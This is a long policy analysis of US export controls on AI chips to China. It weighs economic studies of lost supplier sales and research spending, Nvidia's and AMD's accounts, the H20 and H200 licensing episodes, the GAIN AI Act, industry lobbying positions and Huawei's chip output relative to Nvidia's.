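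Long calls the constant research share a cautious assumption, arguing that companies usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. The opposite is just as plausible for chip designers. A company that skips a generation of chips may lose its customers for good, so it has reason to keep funding research and cut dividends or marketing instead. In that case the research share would rise, and research spending would fall by less than 24%.

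The model also assumes that no other buyer replaces a lost Chinese sale. This is reasonable for basic memory chips, which other buyers can already get easily. But when AI chips are scarce, the seller can sell them to another waiting customer and lose only the difference in price. BIS has required exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, which suggests that supply is limited.

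Long divides the lost sales among foreign firms according to their existing market shares. South Korean companies gain $20.6 billion, European Union companies $15.3 billion, Taiwanese companies $14.1 billion and Japanese companies $12.3 billion. Mainland Chinese companies gain $9.1 billion, or 12%. On these figures, most of the sales lost through decoupling would go to companies from U.S. allies and partners.

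That result applies poorly to AI chips. Long assumes that the United States does not use the foreign-direct product rule, which brings many foreign-made chips under American law, but BIS has applied that rule to AI chips since 2022. Long also assumes that American firms hold half of the Chinese market for every type of chip, although they have 65% of world sales in logic and 25% in memory. This inflates the South Korean gain, most of which comes from memory. With AI chips, Chinese buyers would have fewer foreign substitutes than in the model, so they would have to buy more from Chinese suppliers or do without.

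### A forecast from 2020

Long recalls a similar forecast from 2020, in which the Boston Consulting Group estimated that a technological decoupling from China would cut American chip research spending by $12 billion, or 30%. Those figures imply that the industry was then spending about $40 billion. In 2024 it spent $56.2 billion, 40% more.

The forecast was about total decoupling, which never happened, so it was not wrong. American firms still supplied half of China's chips after the 2019 listing of Huawei and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. But anyone who read the forecast as a warning about the upcoming controls would have expected research spending to shrink, and it grew. Estimates of the effects of total decoupling are a poor guide to the effects of controls that allow most trade to continue.

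### What suppliers lost when BIS listed their customers

In a study published by the New York Fed, Crosignani and colleagues measured losses after they had happened. Two of the four are Federal Reserve economists and two are academics at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They used a commercial database of links between companies to find American firms that were selling to Chinese organisations when BIS added those customers to the Entity List or one of two related lists.

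They compared each of these suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had not lost a customer to a listing. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after it. Because all the firms exported to China, a shock like the 2018–19 tariffs should have affected both groups, so a gap that opened after the listing probably resulted from it. The two groups' dealings with Chinese customers had not been diverging before the listing.

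For share prices the method was different. The economists first estimated how each supplier's shares usually moved with the market and with other standard factors, using a period that ended 50 days before the announcement. They then compared the actual price with the one this pattern predicted. In the 20 days after a listing, suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than predicted, which cost the average supplier $857 million. There were 156 suppliers:

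$857 million × 156 ≈ $134 billion

The study rounds this to $130 billion. Because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, this figure is a one-time loss of value, added up over listings between 2010 and 2022. It measures something different from Long's $77 billion, which is a single year's sales. Results also varied widely around the average, and in a quarter of cases the supplier's shares did at least 2.4% better than predicted.

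The suppliers' financial results justified investors' worries. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar firms. Cash flow fell by a fifth of its usual level and operating profit by a quarter, though the profit estimate is statistically weaker than the others. Banks charged the suppliers higher interest and lent for shorter periods, and the suppliers' term loans fell by nearly half.

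One choice in the method could make these losses look larger. When BIS had listed a Chinese customer more than once, the economists kept its supplier in this part of the study only if the first listing had also hurt the supplier's shares the most. That removed 17 of the 156 cases. They report that including all the suppliers gives similar but noisier results.

The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Their total number of customers fell by about 13%. Over three years they gained no significant number of customers in the United States, and they did not shift towards Europe or towards Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. They also ended 50 to 75% more of their relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and signed up fewer new Chinese customers. The study reports that new Chinese customers fell by 60 to 68%, but its regression results imply a fall of about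 40%. The larger figures seem to come from a dropped minus sign. The coefficient is −0.523, and e^−0.523 − 1 is −41%, whereas e^0.523 − 1 is +69%.

This is the best support for Long's assumption that companies cannot resell what China does not buy. The database counts relationships, not their value, so existing customers might have bought more, but not enough to make up the loss, since revenue still fell by 8.6%.

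Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. They found no significant fall in capital spending, but this does not settle whether research spending fell. American accounting rules treat most research as a running cost, so a company can keep buying machines while it closes laboratories, or the reverse. The lost jobs may have included engineers, but the researchers do not break them down by occupation. Critics who cite the study as proof that controls reduce innovation are going beyond its findings.

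### From listed customers to controlled chips

A listing cuts off one customer from a wide range of American goods, but the supplier can still sell the same goods to that customer's Chinese competitors. The AI-chip rules cut off a whole country from certain products, but the seller can still offer the rest of its catalogue there, as well as weaker products designed to fit the limits, such as Nvidia's H20. A listing would do more harm to a component maker that depended on Huawei, while the country-wide rule would do more harm to a company whose main product is a top AI chip.

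Market conditions matter at least as much. Most of the suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied made electronics or industrial machinery. The listings ran from 2010 to 2022, and the data on share prices and accounts ended just as the AI-chip rules arrived. A firm that loses a buyer of ordinary components has to find another, but after 2022 American cloud companies were competing to buy AI chips, and Nvidia's revenue and research budget both kept growing. Applying the 8.6% fall to AI-chip sellers would therefore be a mistake.

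One co-author of the study still draws a broad conclusion from it. In *Back & Forth 5*, an exchange of essays published by CSIS, Macchiavelli calls export controls "a self-inflicted wound" because they reduce American leverage over China and push Chinese firms towards independence. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS replied that controls do cost American companies sales, but that what matters is their position relative to competitors. On this view, a supplier that loses 8.6% of its revenue while a Chinese rival falls years behind has strengthened its position.

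This is a fair answer to the study, but it depends on foreign suppliers not replacing American ones, as Girishankar and Borman acknowledge when they call for controls that allies share. When an American company loses an order to a Dutch or Japanese one, China still gets the equipment and the American company is weaker relative to its competitors.

### Research spending since the controls

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines the step that the New York Fed study leaves out. It covers the 30 American and allied companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of chip firms, as of September 2024. CSIS used executives' statements on earnings calls to identify the companies affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei and those affected by the October 2022 rules, and treated the rest as a comparison group. It then compared research spending in the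 two years before each event with the two years after, weighting every company equally so that the largest could not dominate the result.

After the Huawei listing, both affected and unaffected companies raised their research spending by about 30%. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the 2022 rules, research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. Patent offices publish applications with an 18-month delay, so CSIS could not yet count patents for that period. CSIS found no executives who said the Huawei listing had reduced their company's innovation.

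These figures rule out the simplest version of the critics' claim, that research fell after the controls, but they are much weaker evidence that the controls did no harm. The companies affected by the 2022 rules sold AI chips, or the memory and machines needed to make them, and demand for those products rose sharply at the same time. CSIS lists this demand first among several possible explanations, which include government subsidies such as those in the US CHIPS Act. A cleaner test would need AI-chip companies that had never sold to China, and there are hardly any. Choosing companies by their place in the index in 2024 may also have left out firms that did badly enough to drop out of it earlier. Executives have good reason to sound confident when they talk to investors.

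We can at least work out how large a loss could be hidden in these numbers. Suppose the controls reduced the affected companies' research by 2.4%, as in Long's Entity List scenario. Without controls their research would then have risen by 72% instead of 68%:

1.68 ÷ 0.976 ≈ 1.72

Nobody could detect a difference that small among 30 companies in the middle of a boom. A 24% loss, as in full decoupling, is another matter:

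1.68 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 2.21

The controls could have done that much damage only if these companies had been on course to raise their research spending by 121% in two years, more than four times as fast as the rest of the industry. Such growth is conceivable in an AI boom, but a critic would have to give a reason to believe it would have happened. The evidence fits a small loss of research and makes a very large one unlikely.

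Long and CSIS disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Long compares research after decoupling with what it would have been without decoupling, while CSIS compares research before and after the controls. Research can grow by 68% and still be lower than it would have been otherwise. Their advice does differ. Long recommends keeping controls to a minimum, whereas CSIS recommends basing them on narrow security reasons, regularly studying their economic impact, and adding new ones only together with allies.

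### How Chinese companies responded

The critics' argument also depends on where the lost business goes. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies replaced American suppliers far more easily than those suppliers replaced their Chinese customers. After a listing, the targeted companies formed roughly 50 to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than similar companies did, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. They suggest that state ownership may make it easier for large Chinese firms to coordinate such a switch.

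Suppliers in countries allied with the United States also gained. Revenue at those already selling to a listed Chinese company rose by about 14 to 17% compared with similar firms, though their profits did not rise significantly. ASML, the study's example, kept selling lithography machines to China for years until the Dutch government restricted its exports under American pressure. This fits Long's expectation that firms in friendly countries would pick up much of the business, and it supports Girishankar and Borman's point that controls without allies are a bad bargain.

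Buyers who switch to a Chinese supplier do not necessarily get an equally good product. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), as summarised by Crosignani and colleagues, found that American controls unintentionally encouraged Chinese innovation that relies less on American technology. Macchiavelli wrote in his essay that there was little or no evidence on how far controls push China to innovate, but some has appeared since or was already available.

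Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report larger effects of export controls on companies in the sanctioned economy. Affected companies sharply reduced their imports of the restricted goods and raised research spending by 49.1%. Their patenting rose by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. They also patented more on unrelated subjects, so they were doing more than copying what they could no longer buy. Domestic suppliers of the restricted goods had a narrower response, more than quadrupling their patent applications related to those goods.

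Girishankar and Borman object to evidence of this kind because Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency through programmes such as "Made in China 2025", so Chinese firms might have done much of this research anyway. The objection works well against anecdotes about a new Huawei phone but less well against a comparison between firms, because a national programme that raised research everywhere would not explain why the affected firms pulled ahead of the rest.

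Patents and research budgets are only inputs to production. A company that has lost its best supplier may need to spend 50% more on research just to make something worse than what it used to buy, and China's patent count does not measure its chip production. Even so, the critics' claim that controls stimulate research abroad has better statistical support than their claim that controls reduce it at home.

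### When giving up sales can pay

A country can gain from an export control even if it loses profits. In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model the United States and China as two powers that trade with each other and compete for influence over other countries. Advanced chips are their leading example. An American company profits from selling these chips to China, but Chinese firms use them to build AI products that they sell around the world. A third country that can buy good Chinese AI would lose less if the United States cut it off from American AI, so the United States can demand less in return for access.

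In the model, American power over a third country is the gap between how well that country does if it accepts American terms and how well it does if it refuses. Restricting chip sales makes Chinese AI more expensive, which makes refusal less attractive. AI producers become more efficient as they sell more, so losing customers raises the Chinese industry's costs and loses it still more customers. The restriction raises American welfare if the two countries' AI products are close substitutes and third countries find the American product valuable. If the products serve different purposes, the United States gains little influence and does better by selling the chips.

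The paper does not estimate how close the substitutes are, so it gives conditions under which restricting sales would be worthwhile but does not judge actual policy. Its measure of welfare also includes payments and political concessions that the US government extracts from third countries, and tighter export restrictions can leave those countries worse off. An official who wants Poland or India to choose American technology willingly may not count those payments and concessions as a benefit.

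In the model, each country starts with a fixed stock of chips, and the money from selling them does not pay for better ones. Clayton and colleagues mention that sales to China might help the American chip industry grow and become more productive, but they leave this effect out of the model. The model therefore cannot show that the gain in influence outweighs the harm to research that critics fear. The Smith Richardson Foundation, the National Science Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs funded the work.

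Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024), in *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, find that the United States could gain from sabotage even without counting political influence. They define sabotage as any policy meant to lower foreign productivity, such as denying China chipmaking equipment. If the policy is mild, foreign factories keep the business and Americans pay more for their chips. If it is severe enough, foreign producers can no longer compete and production moves to the United States. Demand for American workers then raises their wages relative to foreign wages, so an hour of American work buys more imports, which economists call an improvement in the terms of trade. The drawback is that American factories make the chips less efficiently than the foreign ones did.

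The effect on American real income is roughly:

share of spending affected × (terms-of-trade gain − efficiency cost)

Chips account for about 0.5% of American consumption, and the United States imports 57% of the chips it uses. The result also depends on the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in relative costs. The authors try values of 2 and 4. Putting their figures for the chip industry into their full formula gives:

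| Chip imports replaced by American production | Effect on US real income, elasticity 2 | Effect on US real income, elasticity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.03% | −0.07% |
| All | +0.19% | +0.02% |

In the model, partly stopping foreigners from making chips leaves Americans poorer. Stopping them completely makes Americans richer, although the gain almost disappears at the higher elasticity. "Foreign" here means the whole rest of the world, so to replace all its chip imports this way, the United States would have to cripple the factories of Taiwan and South Korea as well as China's. Controls aimed at China alone affect a much smaller part of US chip imports, in the range where the model shows a loss. The model leaves out retaliation and the skill producers gain from experience. Because it is about stopping foreign production, it applies much better to the equipment controls than to a ban on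 selling AI chips.

Some economic theory also supports the critics, including work by the same researchers who find that containment can be worthwhile. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, shows that countries that expect a great power to use trade against them will subsidise alternatives at home, even at some loss to themselves. A great power can therefore end up with more influence if it commits to using less of it. The same three funders and an institute for global business supported this paper.

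By the same calculations, a country's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of a product. The difference between controlling 95% and 85% of the supply is large, because the extra 10% outside its control is enough for a medium-sized economy to get by. The calculations mainly cover financial services, where American power is greatest, and not chips. If AI chips work the same way, a Chinese supplier could weaken Washington's leverage over other countries without matching Nvidia, as long as it had enough acceptable chips to sell to a government that Washington was threatening to cut off.

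## Company accounts of lost sales and continued growth

Company accounts offer a check on these models. Nvidia's matter most because it sells far more AI chips than any rival. Its executives have to be more careful in a filing than in a letter to Congress, because securities law makes them liable for false statements to investors. The filings show what Nvidia sold and spent, but readers can't tell from them what it would have sold without the controls.

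### A chip built to fit the rules

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its limits in October 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is about half the 4,800 threshold and about 15% of the H100's score. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and the TPP formula doesn't count memory speed. Memory speed is especially important for running a finished model, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters as it generates text.

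In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any chip that matched its memory or connection speeds. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and had orders for another $2.5 billion that it could no longer ship. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, reports a resulting charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and supplies the company had committed to buy.

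The government reversed course that summer, granting licences in August, and President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Paoli (2025), in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations, but the stock fell*, reported that Nvidia had sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter just ended. By the time of the annual report, sales under the new licences had reached only about $60 million, and the government's share would be about $9 million. Nvidia sold some of the leftover chips outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge.

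This episode supports the complaint that the controls are unpredictable better than the complaint that they are too broad. Nvidia had built a product to published limits, and officials changed the requirement by letter when the chips were already in stock. If BIS had included memory speed in its 2023 limits, Nvidia would have had no reason to make those chips. But officials had a real technical concern, and Nvidia knew the risk. It had built two earlier chips for China, the A800 and H800, to fit the 2022 limits, and BIS had tightened the rules to cover them a year later.

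### The H200, approved and mostly undelivered

Eight months after stopping sales of the H20 to China, the government agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory is faster than either chip's. Its TPP is within the January 2026 rule's limit for case-by-case review, and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second is below the rule's limit of 6,500.

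The two decisions are hard to reconcile on technical grounds. Nvidia had newer chips by December, so the H200 had fallen further behind the best American hardware, but the H20 was even further behind. The change makes more sense as diplomacy, since Trump announced it after a summit with Xi Jinping. A critic can fairly ask why the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April if the H200, with seven times its score, was acceptable in December.

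BIS attached the conditions described earlier on American priority, remote users and testing in the United States. The 25% tariff also applied. Nvidia got its first H200 licence in February 2026, which covered "small amounts" for named customers. Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

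Sales were slow to follow. Jon Peddie Research put Nvidia's shipments to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, at less than $890 million in the quarter to July 2026, under 1% of the company's data-centre revenue. In the next quarter they reached $2.4 billion, about 2% of data-centre revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume.

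By this point, the main obstacle was the Chinese government rather than American rules. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the stock in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, perhaps six times the $2.4 billion Nvidia sold in that quarter. It would therefore be wrong to count all of the missing sales as a direct cost of US policy, although a critic can argue that earlier American controls provoked Beijing.

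The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres with Chinese customers may cost Nvidia much more. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or 10 to 14% of a year's sales at the latest quarterly rate. Kress replied that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect total revenue. If Kress is right, Jefferies' figure is an estimate of demand from customers who serve China, and Nvidia will lose much less.

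### Nvidia's sales and research since fiscal 2022

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers most of 2025. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from its annual reports, including *Segment Information*, and its quarterly results.

| Period | China revenue | Total revenue | China's share | Research spending | Research as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
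| Fiscal 2022 | 7.1 (by billing address) | 26.9 | 26% | 5.3 | 20% |
| Fiscal 2023 | 5.8 (by billing address) | 27.0 | 21% | 7.3 | 27% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% | 8.7 | 14% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% | 12.9 | 10% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% | 18.5 | 9% |
| May–July 2026 | Under 0.9 (licensed chips only) | 96.2 | Under 1% | 7.1 | 7% |
| August–October 2026 | 2.4 (licensed chips only) | 115.8 | 2% | About 7.7 (estimate) | 7% |

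The last research figure assumes that research took the same 84% of operating expenses as in the previous quarter.

The figures in the China column depend on how Nvidia assigns revenue, and its method has changed. It used to go by the billing location and now goes by the location of the customer's headquarters. For fiscal 2025, the old method gives $17.1 billion from China and the new one gives $25.0 billion. Neither method shows where the chips were shipped. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, points out that Nvidia booked 18% of its fiscal 2025 revenue to customers billed in Singapore, although under 2% of its shipments went there. That gap is not proof of smuggling. Fortune (2025) noted that in one quarter of 2025, Nvidia attributed 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore to customers based in the United States.

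Sales figures based on customers' headquarters include chips that a Chinese company buys for a data centre in Malaysia, and servers that a Chinese manufacturer builds for customers elsewhere. H20 sales account for less than $5 billion of the $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. The rest could include gaming cards, networking equipment and hardware for sites abroad, so the figure is a poor measure of how much AI computing power entered China.

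### What the growth can and cannot prove

Nvidia's accounts fit poorly with Long's assumption that research spending follows revenue. In fiscal 2023 its revenue was flat, mostly because of a slump in gaming, but it raised research spending by 39%. In fiscal 2026 its revenue from Chinese companies fell by 21% while its research spending rose by 43%. Its research spending has also fallen as a share of revenue, to about half the 17.7% that Long uses for the whole industry.

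Nvidia is not short of money for research either. In August 2025 Jensen Huang estimated that China could be worth $50 billion to the company that year if it could sell competitive products there. Suppose Nvidia had lost all of that and would have spent its usual share on research:

$50 billion × 0.086 = $4.3 billion

This would be 23% of its actual research budget, almost the same proportion as in Long's worst case. But Nvidia spent nearly ten times as much, $41.4 billion, on share buybacks and dividends that year, so it could have covered the whole loss by buying back fewer shares.

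Lost sales do not prove that Nvidia did less research. A critic would need to show that the company dropped a project or cut a research budget after a new rule. Nvidia's research spending rose 43% in fiscal 2026, and the company cites more employees, higher pay and a 79% rise in the cost of computing and infrastructure. Some of the increase paid for more expensive work, so the amount of research may not have grown by 43%.

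Nvidia's revenue more than doubled between the third quarters of fiscal 2026 and 2027, but this does not prove that the controls were harmless, because the AI boom obscures their effect, as it does in CSIS's comparison. With free access to China, Nvidia might have grown faster still, or it might have run into the limits of its suppliers, and its accounts are consistent with both possibilities.

The controls could also do damage that would take years to appear in Nvidia's accounts. Laboratories that write their programs for Nvidia's software cannot easily switch to other chips, as Caro explains, and AMD sold similar hardware for years without overcoming this. If Chinese laboratories have to write for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei gains users who find faults in its chips and build tools for them. This is the strongest version of Huang's warning that controls help Chinese rivals, because it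 does not depend on Nvidia being short of cash. Nvidia's past research spending cannot confirm or refute it, since it is a prediction about future competition.

### AMD and an equipment maker

AMD, the second-largest American designer of AI chips for general sale, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. The April 2025 licence requirement also covered its MI308, a chip for China. AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million, and in May it estimated that the controls would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year. It resumed sales under licence and reported $390 million in revenue from the MI308 in China in the last quarter of 2025.

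AMD's revenue still rose by about a third in 2025, to $34.6 billion, and its research spending rose by a quarter, to $8.1 billion. Because AMD spends 23% of its revenue on research, Long's method implies that losing $1.5 billion in sales would cut research spending by about $350 million, or 4%. A cut of that size is more plausible for AMD than for Nvidia, which has much more spare profit. A company trying to catch up with a dominant rival may also suffer more from losing a market where customers are looking for alternatives. The rise in AMD's research spending does not rule out such a cut, since growth elsewhere could have outweighed it.

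China's share of revenue at Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, fell from 37% in fiscal 2024 to 30% in fiscal 2025. The company's total revenue grew by 4%, yet it raised research spending by 10%. Export controls do not explain all of the fall in China, because some customers there had bought heavily the year before and needed fewer machines. Still, contrary to what Long's model predicts, the company protected its research despite modest growth and a shrinking Chinese business, as Nvidia did in fiscal 2023.

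### Would an American buyer have taken the chip?

Supporters of controls often argue that a chip kept from China goes to an American company instead. If so, the controls cost Nvidia little and help American AI developers. Much evidence points to high demand. In its results for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia (2025) quoted Huang as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out". According to TrendForce, Kress told investors that the chips already in use, including models two generations old, were running at full capacity.

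But cloud providers can run out of chips to rent while a chipmaker still has chips to sell. Nvidia made this distinction in September 2025, when it denied reports of a shortage. It said its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had, but that it had enough of both to fill new orders without delay. It also denied that making H20s reduced its supply of other chips.

The H20 write-down supports Nvidia's position on finished chips. If American customers had wanted H20s, Nvidia could have sold them the stock instead of taking a $4.5 billion charge. Nvidia found a buyer outside China for only part of the stock. American companies had little use for a chip that Nvidia had deliberately slowed, because they could get full-strength ones.

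Chips for China require TSMC silicon, advanced packaging and fast memory, and Nvidia could use much of that manufacturing capacity for chips that Americans want. The change takes time, since Nvidia's manufacturing lead times can exceed twelve months. Memory shortages can also affect buyers outside AI. Nvidia expected supply constraints to hold back its gaming business from early 2026, so an extra AI chip for China may mean one fewer graphics card for an American buyer rather than a longer wait for an AI laboratory.

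The argument also fails if American buyers lack somewhere to put the chips. Nvidia says its customers could run short of data centres, energy or capital. A company waiting for a power connection gains nothing from faster delivery. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are a better example for the supporters, because American companies buy the H200 but not the H20, and TSMC used capacity to make chips that then sat idle.

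Nvidia has trouble making both of its main arguments at once. If it has spare capacity, a blocked Chinese sale is a real loss, but that sale would not have delayed any American customer. If capacity is scarce, Americans may have to wait behind Chinese customers, but Nvidia can replace a blocked sale with another order. Kress's assurance about the backlog suggests that capacity is scarce, at least for the newest chips. The company could consistently claim that old chips are plentiful and new ones are scarce, which would justify selling H200s to China but not the newer Blackwell chips.

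The absence of a chip shortage would not settle the security question, because an official who wants to limit Chinese computing power will refuse the sale even if no American wants the chip. Shortages affect how much the refusal costs and whether American developers benefit from it.

### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, tried to give American buyers legal priority for advanced AI chips. Under their GAIN AI Act, companies would have had to certify that American buyers had been able to order the chips and were not still waiting for them before exporting any to China or another country of concern. The Senate included the measure in its version of that year's defence bill.

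Supporters argued that start-ups and universities were struggling to get chips while Nvidia looked for ways to sell more of them to an adversary. They also saw the bill as a modest intervention. A chipmaker with no American backlog could have met the priority condition by showing that it had none.

Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill answered "a problem that does not exist". It warned that the bill would reduce competition worldwide in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips. Huang later called the measure even more harmful to the United States than the AI Diffusion rule. The company did have a practical objection, because orders change constantly, large customers sometimes reserve more than they need, and a seller could lose a foreign sale to a rival while proving that nobody is waiting. But if Nvidia could fill every order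 without delay, as it had said in September, the certificate should have been easy to sign. Its claim about worldwide competition also looks exaggerated for a bill about sales to countries of concern.

Congress left the measure out of the final defence bill in December 2025, after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia still faced a version of the rule a month later, when the same administration, through BIS, wrote American priority into its conditions for H200 sales. Officials could change those conditions without a vote in Congress.

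### Where the companies stand

Nvidia has the most to gain from wider sales, which would bring it more revenue and more developers who depend on its software. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News recalls. The company has since changed its tone. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said in November that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In December Huang told senators that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently, and that the company would comply with whatever policy the government chose. He was answering questions about smuggling by then, so he had good reason to sound cooperative.

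AMD shares Nvidia's interest in foreign sales. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the industry understood the need for security controls, but that other countries would turn to other technology if they could not get America's. In December, Su said AMD was ready to pay the US government its 15% share of the company's sales to China. AMD is smaller than Nvidia, so it also has reason to fear rules that are expensive to follow.

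Anthropic wants tighter controls, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and buys a lot of computing power, so it would benefit commercially if China got fewer chips. It also had something to lose by speaking out, because Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in it. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's argument but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

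Microsoft, which had opposed the Diffusion rule's caps, publicly supported the GAIN AI Act. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it also supported the act. Microsoft's two positions are compatible, because it wanted freedom to put chips in its own data centres abroad and had no need for Nvidia to sell them to Chinese competitors. The act would have moved Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest buyers of AI chips, ahead of Chinese customers in any queue. Amazon also designs its own AI chip, Trainium, and both companies have invested in Anthropic.

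OpenAI has taken a middle position. In March 2025 it advised the White House to keep a tiered system like the Diffusion rule's, admit more countries to the top tier and continue to exclude China. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the rule's withdrawal and told senators that the goal should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", but accepted that some limits were necessary. OpenAI has a reason to oppose caps on friendly countries, where it wants to build data centres, and to support controls on China, whose developers it competes with.

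Investors in start-ups have more mixed interests. The GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for chips, would help the start-ups if it lowered the price of rented computing power. But many of them build on free Chinese models, which might become scarcer if Chinese developers ran short of chips. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, argued in 2025 for selling American chips widely so that Huawei could not become the world's standard supplier. Sacks was speaking for the administration, though, and a start-up that cannot afford its next training run might reasonably prefer the act.

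## Domestic chips, rival models and smuggling in China

The controls have lost Nvidia and its suppliers sales. Even a large loss may be worth bearing if the controls have kept Chinese AI well behind American AI, but any loss is too much if they haven't. Outsiders cannot see what the Chinese military does with AI, so most of the evidence is about civilian companies, including the quality of their chips, how far their models trail American ones, and how many restricted chips they still get.

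Some critics argue that the controls strengthen the rival they are meant to hold back. Mueller argues that cutting Chinese companies off from the best chips helps the Communist Party reach the self-sufficiency it wants. *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, an ITIF article (Castro, 2026), similarly warns that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chipmakers and benefit Chinese ones. Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing had chosen self-sufficiency long before Washington imposed any restrictions.

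### Beijing's chip policy before and after the controls

Defenders of the US controls are right that the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips. The Chinese government opened its first national chip fund in 2014. A year later it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. The United States did not put Huawei on the Entity List until 2019 or control AI chips until 2022.

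The controls may have increased China's chip subsidies. Beijing opened a second chip fund in 2019, a few months after the Huawei listing, and a third in May 2024, 19 months after the first AI-chip rule. Mueller puts the third at $47 billion, about as large as the first two together. But the timing doesn't establish that the controls caused this, because a government that had already spent ten years subsidising chips might have done it anyway.

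The critics' argument about customers is stronger. Subsidies can pay for a chip factory, but they do not make an internet company choose a slower chip over a faster one. Once Chinese companies could no longer count on Nvidia, they had a commercial reason to try domestic suppliers and help them improve. The statistical studies of listed companies found this kind of switching.

Beijing has since added orders of its own. Castro cites reports that the authorities told state-funded data centres in November 2025 to use Chinese AI chips, and in January 2026 discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200, although many wanted it. BIS eased its policy on the H200 that same month. A defender of the controls can conclude that Beijing would shut Nvidia out whatever Washington did, so lifting them would not win the market back. A critic can answer that Beijing had learned not to rely on American permission.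 Huo Jianguo, a Chinese trade expert, makes the critic's point in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, saying of Washington's controls, "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses."

Both could be true, and in either case the Chinese market of 2021 no longer exists. This weakens Huang's argument that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because Beijing has to let them buy the chips first. American rules are also harder to credit with all of the shortage in China, because by 2026 the Chinese government was causing some of it.

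### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) compared its output with Nvidia's for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. They estimated how many chips each company will produce in 2026 and converted the totals into H100 equivalents based on speed. The last row below is the product of their figures, on the assumption that every chip is the company's best.

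| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | About 6 million |
| Speed of the best chip, in H100s | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Total, in H100s | 750,000 | 21 million |

On these rounded numbers, Nvidia's output is 28 times Huawei's, close to Somala and Bye's figure of 25 times. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as a chip Nvidia first shipped in 2022, so Somala and Bye put Huawei about four years behind.

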